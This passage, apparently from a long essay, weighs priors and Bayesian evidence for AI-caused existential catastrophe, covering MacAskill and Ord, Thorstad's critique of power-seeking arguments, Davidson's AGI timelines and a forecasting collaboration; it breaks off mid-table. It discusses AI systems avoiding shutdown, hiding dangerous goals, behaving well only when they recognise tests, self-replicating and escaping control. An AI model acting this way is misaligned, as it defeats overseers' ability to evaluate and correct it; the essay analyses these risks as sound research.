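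If MacAskill is right, his argument counts against the view that superintelligent AI will fix the course of the whole future within decades, because that view implies that we are among the most influential people ever. He names Bostrom and Yudkowsky as the view's best-known proponents. But the argument does not give a low prior for extinction. Its first premise assumes that civilization survives, and if AI killed everyone this century, there would be no trillions of later people to compare our influence with. MacAskill later clarified that his target was the combined claim that this is the most influential century and that an enormous future lies ahead. The argument therefore counts against the combined belief that AI threatens humanity now, that we can do something about it, and that success would lead to a vast future. A pessimist who expects extinction whatever anyone does could accept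 all four premises.

Toby Ord replied below the 2019 post that its conclusion depended mostly on the prior, and that the prior was the wrong one. Extinction and a permanent takeover of the future by one set of values can each happen only once. If such an event comes early, it prevents later ones, so early centuries are more likely to contain it than late ones. Assuming that none has happened yet, Ord applied Laplace's rule to 2,000 centuries and got a chance of about 1 in 2,000 for the next century. A variant that puts more credence on chances near 0 and 1 gave about 1 in 4,000.

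Ord then argued for counting people instead of centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the next century is more like a twentieth of human history than a two-thousandth. This gave him a prior of 5%, or 2.5% with the variant, and he thought the evidence could easily raise it above 10%.

The hundredfold jump from 0.05% to 5% comes entirely from changing what counts as a trial, so Ord's method still depends on the choice of reference class. He accepted that choosing a prior is "a bit of an art". His stronger point was that MacAskill's conclusion requires near-certainty about that choice. If you give Ord's 5% a tenth of the weight and MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 the rest, the combined prior is 0.5%, about 500 times MacAskill's figure.

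MacAskill had several objections to the Laplace approach:

- It would have made the first human 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow.
- The result depends on whether the count begins with the first mammals, the first humans or the industrial revolution.
- The probabilities don't add up. In a population known to be three, somebody must be the most influential, but the rule gives the three of them a total of only 3/4.
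- The rule gives the same prior to a takeover by any values as to a takeover by fascist values in particular, although the second is only one way the first could happen.

Ord replied that he would use the rule only where an early event rules out later ones or where the population size is very uncertain, not for traits like strength in a population of known size. He agreed that overlapping hypotheses need different starting points. He also objected that MacAskill's approach seemed to make extinction in the next century almost impossible before anyone had looked at the evidence. In the published chapter, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a red herring. He agrees that people who live early are more likely to be influential, but would treat this as evidence to weigh later instead of building it into the prior.

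MacAskill and Ord disagree partly because they were assigning priors to different claims. MacAskill's claim is about rank, where somebody has to come first, while Ord's is about whether an event happens. AI catastrophe is an event, so a sceptic who wants a prior for it should start with something like Ord's method, which can still give 0.05% but can also give 5%.

MacAskill himself says the prior should rise a good deal because humanity still lives on one planet and technology is advancing unusually fast. He thinks these facts make it plausible that the most influential people will live in the next few thousand years, but not that they are alive now. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticizes both MacAskill's definition of influence and his arguments.

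### An argument that nobody has proved

A sceptic can argue, without using base rates, that people who predict a catastrophe have to make the case for it and haven't. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) is a detailed version of this argument. It addresses Carlsmith's six-premise argument, and in particular the idea of instrumental convergence, on which much of that argument depends.

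Instrumental convergence is the idea that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an AI system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing power, and it can't prove anything if someone switches it off. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

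- **Goal Realization:** things like power would help many kinds of agent achieve their goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** many kinds of agent are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Very few people want to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but Thorstad thinks its leading defences support much weaker claims.

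One defence is that developers will build misaligned systems, meaning systems with goals that people don't want them to have. In one real example, developers rewarded a simple agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned the goal of collecting keys instead and ignored the chests.

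Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept human disempowerment. He adds that the known examples of misalignment mostly involve very simple systems, and that language models have a much better grasp of what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and had to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

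The chat is weak evidence. It shows that the model can recognize a terrible plan when someone describes one, but not how a far more capable system would act on a long task of its own. As Thorstad notes, a system with dangerous goals would have a reason to hide them, so it might well have given the same answer.

The other defence is a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 about an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. Suppose the agent can end up switched off or in any of three other states, and the four outcomes have different rewards. If you shuffle those rewards in every possible way, being switched off is best in only a quarter of the shuffles. With 99 other states, it would be best in 1%. The theorems generalise this, showing that on most shuffles an agent does at least as well by keeping more options open. Turner and colleagues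 conjectured that capable agents would therefore tend to gather resources at others' expense.

Thorstad has three objections. First, avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and having more options in Turner's sense is just as useful to an agent that wants to save the whales. Second, he imagines replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same theorems, most shuffles would now favour Dreamland, so either the danger has an easy fix or counting outcomes is a poor guide to what an intelligent agent will do. Third, he argues that training doesn't assign goals by shuffling them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than harm her, and that isn't a matter of luck, even though there are many more ways to harm her.

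These objections seem strong against anyone who treats the theorems as proof that AI will seek power, but they do less damage to the overall case for concern. Bales and colleagues advise reading such arguments as attempts to show plausibility rather than proof. They add that people might deliberately give AI systems power-seeking goals, in which case the concern wouldn't depend on instrumental convergence. Thorstad also requires the arguments to show what "a wide range" of agents would do, whereas Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power in very damaging ways. If AI systems' goals aren't random, the risk depends on which goals training produces. Thorstad is optimistic about those goals, but he doesn't prove his view either.

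How much an unproved premise should lower a probability depends on how likely it is that someone would have found a good argument if the conclusion were true. Suppose you give catastrophe a 5% chance, and think that if the danger were real, there would be an even chance of someone having found a convincing argument by now. If no one could have found such an argument were the danger not real, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, and your estimate falls to about 2.6%. To get from 5% to one in a million this way, you would need to be 99.998% confident that someone would have found a convincing argument if the danger were real.

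Carlsmith's premises give a similar result. His third premise is that safe systems are much harder to build, and his fourth is that some systems will seek power. Cutting the probability of each to a tenth of his estimate lowers his total from 5% to 0.05%. That would make him a clear sceptic, but 0.05% is still about 500 times one in a million. To go much lower, a person needs positive reasons to think that a premise is false. Thorstad's paper contains no probability, and his 0.00002% comes from his earlier review of Carlsmith's report.

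### A less arbitrary prior for AGI

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson tries to set a prior with fewer arbitrary choices. The report deals with the arrival of AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, and has since heard only how much effort people have put into AI and that they haven't yet built AGI.

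After 64 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But it would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that it would have given them a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson therefore bases the first-year probability on other cases, such as ambitious technologies that scientists set out to build and inventions that transformed work. He favours a value between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

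If the first-year probability is 1 in 300, 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. Davidson also treats each 1% increase in research effort or computing power as a trial. Both were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain many trials, which raises the estimate. He then combines the methods and assigns some probability to AGI being impossible.

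| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in the first year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Initial credence that AGI is impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The low and high cases also differ in when serious research began and in how much weight each kind of trial gets. All of these are judgment calls, as Davidson says repeatedly, but his framework still shows what a sceptic about AGI has to believe. If only calendar years count, a probability of AGI by 2100 below 1% requires a first-year chance of less than about 1 in 7,900, and Davidson finds anything below 1 in 3,000 hard to justify. The failures so far can't bring the probability that low, because researchers have been trying for only a few decades.

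He calculated these figures before the recent advances in AI, on the basis that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. Updating them would mean adding the years of failure since then, replacing his forecasts of research effort and computing power with what happened, and adjusting the weights on the different methods. The calendar-year version is easy to redo. With a first-year probability of 1 in 300 and no AGI by the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from about 4% to 2.6%, mainly because less time is left.

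Given how much AI systems have improved, it would be odd to conclude that AGI by 2036 has become less likely. The framework ignores that improvement by design, because the person in isolation hears only that AGI hasn't arrived. Epoch AI reports that Davidson thought this omission made his near-term estimates too high, since the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. It now more likely makes them too low. To bring the estimate up to date, someone would also have to judge how much more probable today's systems are if AGI is close than if it is far away.

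Someone who accepts Davidson's 20% chance of AGI by 2100 can still put the chance of an AGI-caused catastrophe by then below 1%, provided they think AGI, if developed, has less than a 5% chance of causing one by that date.

### Where the burden of proof lies

Thorstad thinks governments now pay so much attention to existential risk from AI that the argument for it must be correspondingly strong, while the philosopher Huw Price thinks who has to prove what should depend on the stakes. Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when he wrote his essay, treats the burden of proof as a question about priors. He suggests that when people react to a claim with "that's too wild", they usually have some simple way of looking at it that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, most start-ups don't become the next Google, so a founder who expects to should explain what is different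 about theirs. On this view, the burden of proof grows with the gap between the simple estimate and the claim.

Karnofsky finds that distance fairly small for the arrival of transformative AI. He gave it more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. Davidson's central figures for the same years are 8%, 13% and 20%. The largest gap, for 2100, is a factor of eight in odds. Karnofsky discloses that his employer published Davidson's report, which he uses as a yardstick, but a sceptic could instead use Davidson's low case of 5% by 2100. The gap would then be a factor of 38, which is a heavier burden of proof but not an impossible one.

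The burden of proof is heavier for Karnofsky's claim that this could be the most important century, to which he gave a probability of 15% to 30%. A simple count of past and future centuries suggests a prior between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, or far less if civilization lasts for billions of years. Karnofsky argues for the top of that range. Human civilization is only about 10,000 years old and has already begun exploring the solar system, so if it ever spreads through the galaxy, it may well start within the next 100,000 years. By his own reckoning, his estimate would still be roughly 100 times too high without evidence specific to this century.

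He also objects to rules that would reject any claim of this kind whatever its details, such as refusing to believe anything that sounds wild or lacks an expert consensus. Some people presumably will live in the most important century, and if they followed such a rule, they would reliably conclude that they don't. MacAskill could answer that people following a looser rule would have been wrong in many other centuries, including Li Si's. Which mistake is worse depends on how much harm each would do as well as how often it would happen.

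## How much evidence it takes to raise a low prior

People who start from a low prior often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, a slogan that the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous. Bayes's rule gives the slogan an exact meaning. The likelihood ratio required equals the target odds divided by the prior odds. A claim with prior odds of 1 to 999 needs a ratio of 999 to reach 50%, and one with prior odds of 1 to 999,999 needs a ratio of 999,999.

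Evidence is extraordinary in this sense when it would be far less likely if the claim were false than if it were true. A line of small print in a newspaper can qualify, so the evidence doesn't have to be strange or dramatic.

### Hume's miracles and Price's lottery

The philosopher David Hume made the classic case for demanding strong evidence before believing an improbable claim in a 1748 essay on miracles. He argued that we trust witnesses because experience shows that they are usually right, but experience also shows, without exception, that the dead stay dead. Testimony that someone rose from the dead should therefore convince us only if its falsehood would be "more miraculous" than the resurrection.

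Richard Price, a minister and mathematician, replied to Hume in 1767 that we often rightly believe reports of very improbable events (Earman reprints the reply in *Hume's Abject Failure*). Price imagined a newspaper that is right only two times in three. When it prints a lottery result, Hume's rule seems to require readers to reject the report, because that particular result was far less likely than a mistake by the newspaper. Price thought this absurd, because if the newspaper is right about lottery results two times in three, its report has a two in three chance of being true.

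The likelihood ratio shows why Price was right about the lottery. Suppose there are 10,000 tickets and the newspaper names ticket 79. If 79 won, the newspaper had a 2 in 3 chance of printing it. If another ticket won, the newspaper had to make a mistake and also pick 79 from the 9,999 wrong numbers, which has a chance of about 1 in 30,000. The ratio is about 20,000, enough to raise the probability that 79 won from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 3. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, corrects Hume's rule accordingly, requiring that a false report of that specific event, rather than any mistake at all, be less probable than the event.

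The lottery is a special case, though, and Price applied its reasoning too broadly. He claimed that if a witness who is right nine times in ten reports that someone drew the only black ball from a heap of 100, the report is 90% likely to be true. But a witness who gets the colour of a white ball wrong can only call it black, so the likelihood ratio is 9 and the report is only about 8% likely to be true.

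The analogy also fails if someone has a reason to give that particular false report. Price himself noted that we would readily believe that ticket 1500 was drawn first but hesitate over ticket 1, which makes a better story. If the newspaper's clerk had a bet on ticket 79 and printed it in half of his false reports, the ratio would fall from 20,000 to 4.

A warning that AI will cause a catastrophe is more like the report of a black ball than the report of ticket 79, because experts can say only a few broad things about where AI is heading, and people may give this warning out of fear, ambition or honest error even if it is false. Reassurance has the same weakness, particularly when it comes from people who sell AI. A single expert's opinion in either direction probably has a likelihood ratio closer to 2 than to 20,000.

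### The ratios that AI sceptics would need

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration in 2023. By the end, the sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. These are odds of about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4, so raising the sceptics' median to the worried group's would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 210. Raising Thorstad's estimate from 0.00002% to 20% would take a ratio of about 1.25 million.

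| Starting probability | Ratio needed for 1% | For 20% | For 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 8.4 | 210 | 830 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10,000 | 250,000 | 1 million |
| 0.00002% | 51,000 | 1.25 million | 5 million |

Fairly modest evidence could raise the median sceptic's estimate in the collaboration past the 1% threshold that defines a sceptic. The same ratios apply in reverse, so someone at 20% should come down to 0.12% only after seeing evidence about 210 times more probable if there will be no catastrophe than if there will be one.

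### Adding up modest evidence

The ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so no single observation has to supply the whole ratio. Eight pieces that are each twice as likely if the claim is true have a combined ratio of 256, which would raise an estimate of 0.12% to 24%. Starting from Thorstad's estimate, it would take 21 such pieces to pass 20%.

In 1838 Charles Babbage, who designed early mechanical computers, used this fact against Hume by showing that enough independent witnesses can establish any event whose prior isn't zero. Earman adds that the witnesses don't have to be reliable. Suppose each of them reports a miracle 90% of the time when one has happened and 60% of the time when none has. They are wrong more often than right when there is no miracle, but each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so 35 reports would raise a probability of 0.00002% to 20%.

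The witnesses must be independent, meaning that once you know whether the event happened, hearing one witness's report doesn't help you predict another's. A shared source breaks this condition. Many people who believe aliens abducted them draw similar pictures of their captors, which Earman attributes to the influence of television and other media.

A shared source also limits how much people's agreement counts as evidence, however many of them agree. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a mistaken but persuasive book would have convinced every AI researcher of the danger. Then unanimous concern would have at least a 5% chance of occurring even if there were no danger, so its likelihood ratio couldn't be more than 20. A ratio of 20 would raise a prior of 0.12% to only 2.3%. Agreement among sceptics is limited in the same way if they all rely on the observation that no technology has ever wiped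 us out.

### Is strong evidence common?

Xu argues in *Strong Evidence is Common* that people constantly get evidence with likelihood ratios in the millions. When someone asked his name, he said "Mark Xu". Perhaps one person in a million has that name, but the listener would probably then have bet at 20 to 1 that it was on his driving licence. The implied likelihood ratio is 20 million, which is 16 times what Thorstad would need to reach 20%. Xu warns that people who work through Bayes's rule explicitly may be biased towards middling probabilities.

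His example works for the same reason as the lottery, since hardly anyone who isn't called Mark Xu would claim to be. One reader replied that they would have been suspicious if he had introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of the post, gives the opposite example. Its narrator says no when asked whether he is evil, and the listener learns little because evil people would say the same. The parody puts the ratio below 2.

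Marcello Herreshoff objected in the discussion of Xu's post that if one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forgery, inspecting driving licences can't make you more than 99.9% sure of someone's name. He concluded that strong evidence more often makes an unlikely idea worth considering than it makes a plausible idea nearly certain. This limit on certainty is less of a problem for AI risk, where going from one in a million to 5% would already matter a great deal. Ronny Fernandez suggested that truly extraordinary claims have priors far below one in a million, so even a ratio of 20 million might not be enough.

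In an earlier post, *Three Things I've Learned About Bayes' Rule*, Xu conceded that when he does the calculation explicitly, he tends to put the likelihood ratio between 1 to 100 and 100 to 1. He thinks this may be sensible, because a person confused enough to need the calculation probably doesn't have strong evidence. People are confused in this way about AI catastrophe. Xu's example does show that evidence can overcome a prior of one in five million. MacAskill doubted that informal arguments could supply a ratio of 10 million, and if he is right, it must be because people often find such arguments for false conclusions too.

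### Priors that no observation could overcome

Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) describes a prior too low for even striking evidence to overcome. A stranger claims to control the simulation we live in and offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) for $5. You reply that you are very unlikely to have so much influence, and give his claim a probability below one in a googolplex. He then snaps his fingers, and his giant silhouette fills the sky. With a prior that low, you apparently have to keep believing he is a fraud.

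No sight could convince you, because you might be hallucinating. If there is even a one in a trillion chance of hallucinating the whole episode, the likelihood ratio can't be more than a trillion, which is far too small to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex. More miracles wouldn't help, since one hallucination could include them all.

Yudkowsky presents this as a problem for anyone who makes a claim's probability shrink in proportion to its stakes. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends extreme confidence that such a stranger is lying or mistaken. It says that refusing to hand over your wallet obviously isn't irrational, and that dogmatism is the most promising way to justify refusing. The post also accepts that evidence might change a prior that severely penalizes large effects. That seems right for most such priors,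 but in practice no evidence could raise a prior of one in a googolplex enough to matter.

No published estimate of AI risk above zero is nearly this low. Someone would have to start below about 1 in 100 trillion for a ratio of a trillion to leave them below 1%, and that is 20 million times lower than Thorstad's estimate. But a sceptic without such a low prior could still behave like Yudkowsky's listener by explaining away each new observation.

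Earman's attitude to alien abductions is a better model. He wouldn't believe in them even if hundreds of millions of people claimed to have been abducted, but pieces of a flying saucer would sway him. A prior low enough to outweigh all those reports would also outweigh the saucer, unless the saucer were even stronger evidence. He therefore keeps his prior well above zero and doubts that the witnesses are independent and reliable. An AI sceptic can likewise assign a survey of worried researchers a likelihood ratio near 1 and still keep a prior that other evidence could raise.

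### Arguments as evidence

Most of the case for AI catastrophe consists of arguments, and an argument can be evidence. Its likelihood ratio is how many times more likely you would be to come across an argument that persuasive if its conclusion were true than if it were false.

How much a persuasive argument should raise a low prior depends on how people searched for it. Suppose a researcher with no stake in the matter has a 20% chance of coming across a persuasive argument for a conclusion if it is true and a 2% chance if it is false. Finding one should then multiply the odds that the conclusion is true by 10. If 100 clever people each search independently with the same chances, at least one will almost certainly succeed if the conclusion is true, but there is still an 87% chance that someone will if it is false. Hearing that a persuasive argument exists should then multiply the odds by only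 about 1.15. People who worry about AI have spent two decades looking for arguments, and some of their critics have spent years looking for rebuttals, so both sides' arguments should be discounted for this reason. An argument can still be strong evidence if it is much better than the best one you would expect a determined search to produce for a false conclusion.

Long chains of reasoning need a further discount because each extra step could introduce an unnoticed error. Some well-known "proofs" that 1 equals 2 rely on an inconspicuous division by zero, and a schoolchild who can't find the mistake is still right to think there is one. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the worried participants were more willing to give weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help predict the future. Nobody can check a long argument about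 future AI as reliably as mathematicians can check a long proof line by line.

An argument can change a rational person's mind even when it contains no new facts. Textbook Bayesian theory rules this out because it assumes that people already know everything that follows from their beliefs, which real people don't. For example, many people would guess that in a room of 23 people, two are unlikely to share a birthday. If someone then points out that 23 people form 253 pairs, and that the chance of a match is slightly above 50%, they should raise their estimate, even though they have learned nothing new about the people in the room.

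An argument about AI can work the same way. Someone might know that companies train AI systems to complete tasks, and that a system can't complete a task after being switched off, but never have connected the two facts. A worried reader could likewise notice something they had overlooked when they read Thorstad's point that most of Turner's shuffled rewards would favour a harmless Dreamland. But once someone has understood an argument, being reminded of it shouldn't change their estimate.

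### Counting an argument twice

Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.01%, hears the argument that AI systems will seek power, gives it a likelihood ratio of 12, and ends at 0.12%. A friend then says that she can't be taking the argument seriously if her estimate is still so low, and persuades her to apply the 12 again. Her estimate rises to 1.4% only because she has counted the same argument twice.

The mistake can also lower an estimate. The sceptic might cut hers from 0.12% to 0.05% because the argument has many holes. But she already accounted for those holes when she gave the argument a ratio of 12 instead of 200. She should go lower only if she has found a new hole or decides that she underestimated the old ones.

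How a strong argument should change your estimate depends on what the estimate already included. If you had never considered the case for AI risk, a strong argument should raise your estimate. If you were at 20% because you assumed that the experts had an excellent argument, and it turns out to be merely good, you should lower your estimate. A reader of the economics site Econlib (2019) thought, however, that an argument weaker than you expected was no reason to revise your view if it was still very strong.

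The same fact can also be counted twice, first to suggest a hypothesis and then to support it. Richard Price wrote about half of the essay published under Thomas Bayes's name, including its numerical examples. Stigler (2018) points out in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* that Price, unusually for his time, thought it necessary to allow for the possibility that the data used to test a hypothesis had also suggested it. Someone who first thought of a theory about rogue AI agents because OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face should be careful about citing the hack as a successful prediction of that theory, and the next incident would be a better test.

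### Which observations would matter

Evidence can be consistent with a hypothesis without supporting it. Clearer Thinking, which publishes lessons on reasoning, gives the example of a suspected card cheat who is wearing a watch. She would be just as likely to wear one if she were honest.

For the same reason, an observation that both sides expect can do little to settle their disagreement. The adversarial collaboration's sceptics, for example, were 90% sure that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economic work by 2100. Since they thought a catastrophe very unlikely, they must have been almost as sure that AI would do so if no catastrophe were coming. Even if AI were certain to reach that level before a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio for them would be only about 1.1. A ratio of 210 requires an observation that has at most a 1 in 210 chance of occurring if no catastrophe is coming.

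This also limits how often sceptics can expect to change their minds. If an event would raise someone's estimate from 0.12% to 20%, they can't consistently give that event more than a 0.6% chance, because 20% of 0.6% is already their whole 0.12%. For Thorstad, the maximum is one in a million.

The probabilities in the next table are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

| Observation | Probability if AI will cause a catastrophe | Probability if it won't | Likelihood ratio |
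|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at nearly all paid work | 98% | 90% | 1.1 |
| An AI agent escapes from a test and hacks a company | 99% | 80% | 1.2 |
| Several labs find that their best models have dangerous hidden goals that retraining doesn't remove | 40% | 2% | 20 |
| An AI system spreads across the internet and survives a year of efforts to remove it | 30% | 1% | 30 |

The first two observations together would raise 0.12% to only 0.16%. Either of the last two alone would raise it above 2%. Multiplying their ratios gives 600, which would raise the estimate to 42%, but this treats them as independent. If the labs had already found stubborn hidden goals, a system that spreads and resists removal would be less surprising even if no catastrophe followed. Suppose its probability were then 50% before a catastrophe and 10% otherwise. Observing that system would multiply the odds by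 only 5, and the estimate would be 11%.

Real indicators may be much weaker than this. The top ones in the adversarial collaboration included whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI can operate and replicate on its own. As an example of a fairly informative question, Rosenberg and colleagues describe one whose answer could move a sceptic from 1% to 3.37%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. It would take five independent results of that strength to move someone from 0.12% to above 20%.

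Good behaviour by AI systems is harder to interpret, because a dangerous system might behave well until it was strong enough to stop. Suppose such a system would fail 10% of tests and a safe one would fail 1%. A failed test multiplies the odds of danger by 10 and a passed test multiplies them by 0.91, so anyone who would be alarmed by a failure has to be slightly reassured by a pass. Twenty independent passes would cut the odds of danger by a factor of almost seven. But if a system can recognize tests and behaves well in all of them for that reason, the twentieth pass adds almost no evidence to the first.

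## How sceptics responded to the arguments and to later events

Sceptics might raise their estimates in response to better arguments or to events. The best evidence on arguments comes from the adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. Eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI spent eight weeks working out why they disagreed, and finished almost as far apart as they had started. The evidence on events is patchier. AI has advanced faster than most forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament expected, but the typical sceptic in the collaboration had said in advance that new capabilities alone would hardly change their view of extinction risk.

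### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the project. They later published a journal article about it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025). The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

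The sceptics began by reading Karnofsky's essays on why this century could be the most important. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarize the other's views. Most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

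| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the start | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points. In odds, the worried group's median fell from about 330 times the sceptics' to about 210 times.

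Much of this movement had little to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously in the months after GPT-4's release than they had expected. One of them went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. Only one of the six mentioned anything like a new argument, citing a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and a sixth increase only corrected a typo. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, even though their median rose.

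It is unlikely that these sceptics were unmoved because nobody had explained the case to them. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side. The sceptics credited the worried side with points about rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence and commercial pressure to cut corners, all of which the worried participants had listed themselves. But as a reader pointed out below the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, the sceptics left out the first argument on the worried group's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The omission matters because several sceptics defended their estimates by saying that many things would have to go wrong.

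The project is much weaker evidence about sceptics in general. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited sceptics whose estimates were still below 1% after months of discussion in the tournament, so anyone the arguments could easily persuade was probably no longer eligible. The worried participants were known for presenting their view well. Few people in either group were therefore likely to change sides.

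Another reader thought that the failure to persuade the sceptics counted heavily against the case for AI risk. This reader wrote that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that can't persuade a group of clever people with good forecasting records is probably wrong too. The reader added that worried people have more reason to be biased, because if they are right, they may be among the most important people in history. The point about bias seems fair. But given how the institute chose the sceptics, most of them would probably have kept their views whether the case was good or bad, so the failure to persuade them isn't much evidence either way.

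Modest changes in belief are also normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars asked said a collaboration had changed their own beliefs or their opponent's, 24% said it had not, and 41% gave an answer too complicated to put in either group. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the AI forecasters mostly had only each other's reasoning to consider.

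### Where the two groups still disagreed

Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economic work by 2100, with a median estimate of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried participants. They disagreed about what would happen after that.

The two groups' views on speed were among their largest differences. When asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said never. The sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks to keep needing people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and they expected robots to lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance, compared with the worried group's 4%, that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, for example because it cost too much. The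 worried group expected AI to speed up AI research, and they thought a system could act without robots, through computer networks or by bribing or blackmailing people.

The groups also disagreed about what goals AI systems would have and how society would behave. Sceptics argued that only a small share of possible goals would give an AI a reason to kill everyone. One sceptic, Gus (all names are aliases), thought an AI might be just as happy doing pure mathematics. The worried participants replied that an AI indifferent to people could still kill them as a side effect of using the Earth's resources. Sceptics expected early signs of danger to provoke a strong response, while the worried group thought competition would make developers careless.

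These disputes rested on a disagreement about theory. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill a species that had lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, while the worried participants thought it was the claim that humanity would go on surviving alongside something more intelligent than itself. Blake, a sceptic, thought the world was so complex that the worried side's scenarios, though reasonable on paper, would bear little relation to what happened.

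Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as a difference in worldview, and it may be one. A reader of their summary suggested a simpler explanation. People who predict a break with the past have no earlier cases to cite, so they have to rely on theory, while people who expect the future to be like the past can use it as evidence. If so, the worried participants might reason much like the sceptics on other subjects. The institute would like to find out whether the difference persists in debates on other topics.

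The definition of the outcome also accounts for part of the disagreement. The project counted only human extinction, or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. It did not count a future in which AI took permanent control of a large human population and kept it comfortable. The sceptics' 0.12% therefore can't be compared directly with estimates that include a permanent loss of control.

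Including less extreme disasters brought the groups' estimates only somewhat closer. The medians were 1% and 32% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The groups came closest on a broader set of outcomes over a longer period, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Worried participants |
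|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The figures for the periods don't add up to the total because each is a separate median. The worried participants expected the danger to come this century or probably not at all, while the sceptics expected most of it to come later. A typical sceptic doubted that AI would cause extinction by 2100, but not that it might cause serious harm over the next few centuries.

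### Looking for questions that could settle it by 2030

The participants' main task was to find cruxes that would have an answer by 2030. They and the institute's staff came up with about 250 ideas. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of 33 ideas and about an hour on each of four. For every question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

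Rosenberg and colleagues scored the questions in two ways. A question's value of information is how much a person expects the answer to change their own estimate. Its value of discrimination is how much closer the answer is expected to bring two people's estimates. The question with the highest value of discrimination was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild".

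Blake and a worried participant called Yael were the median pair on this question.

| Probability of existential catastrophe | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
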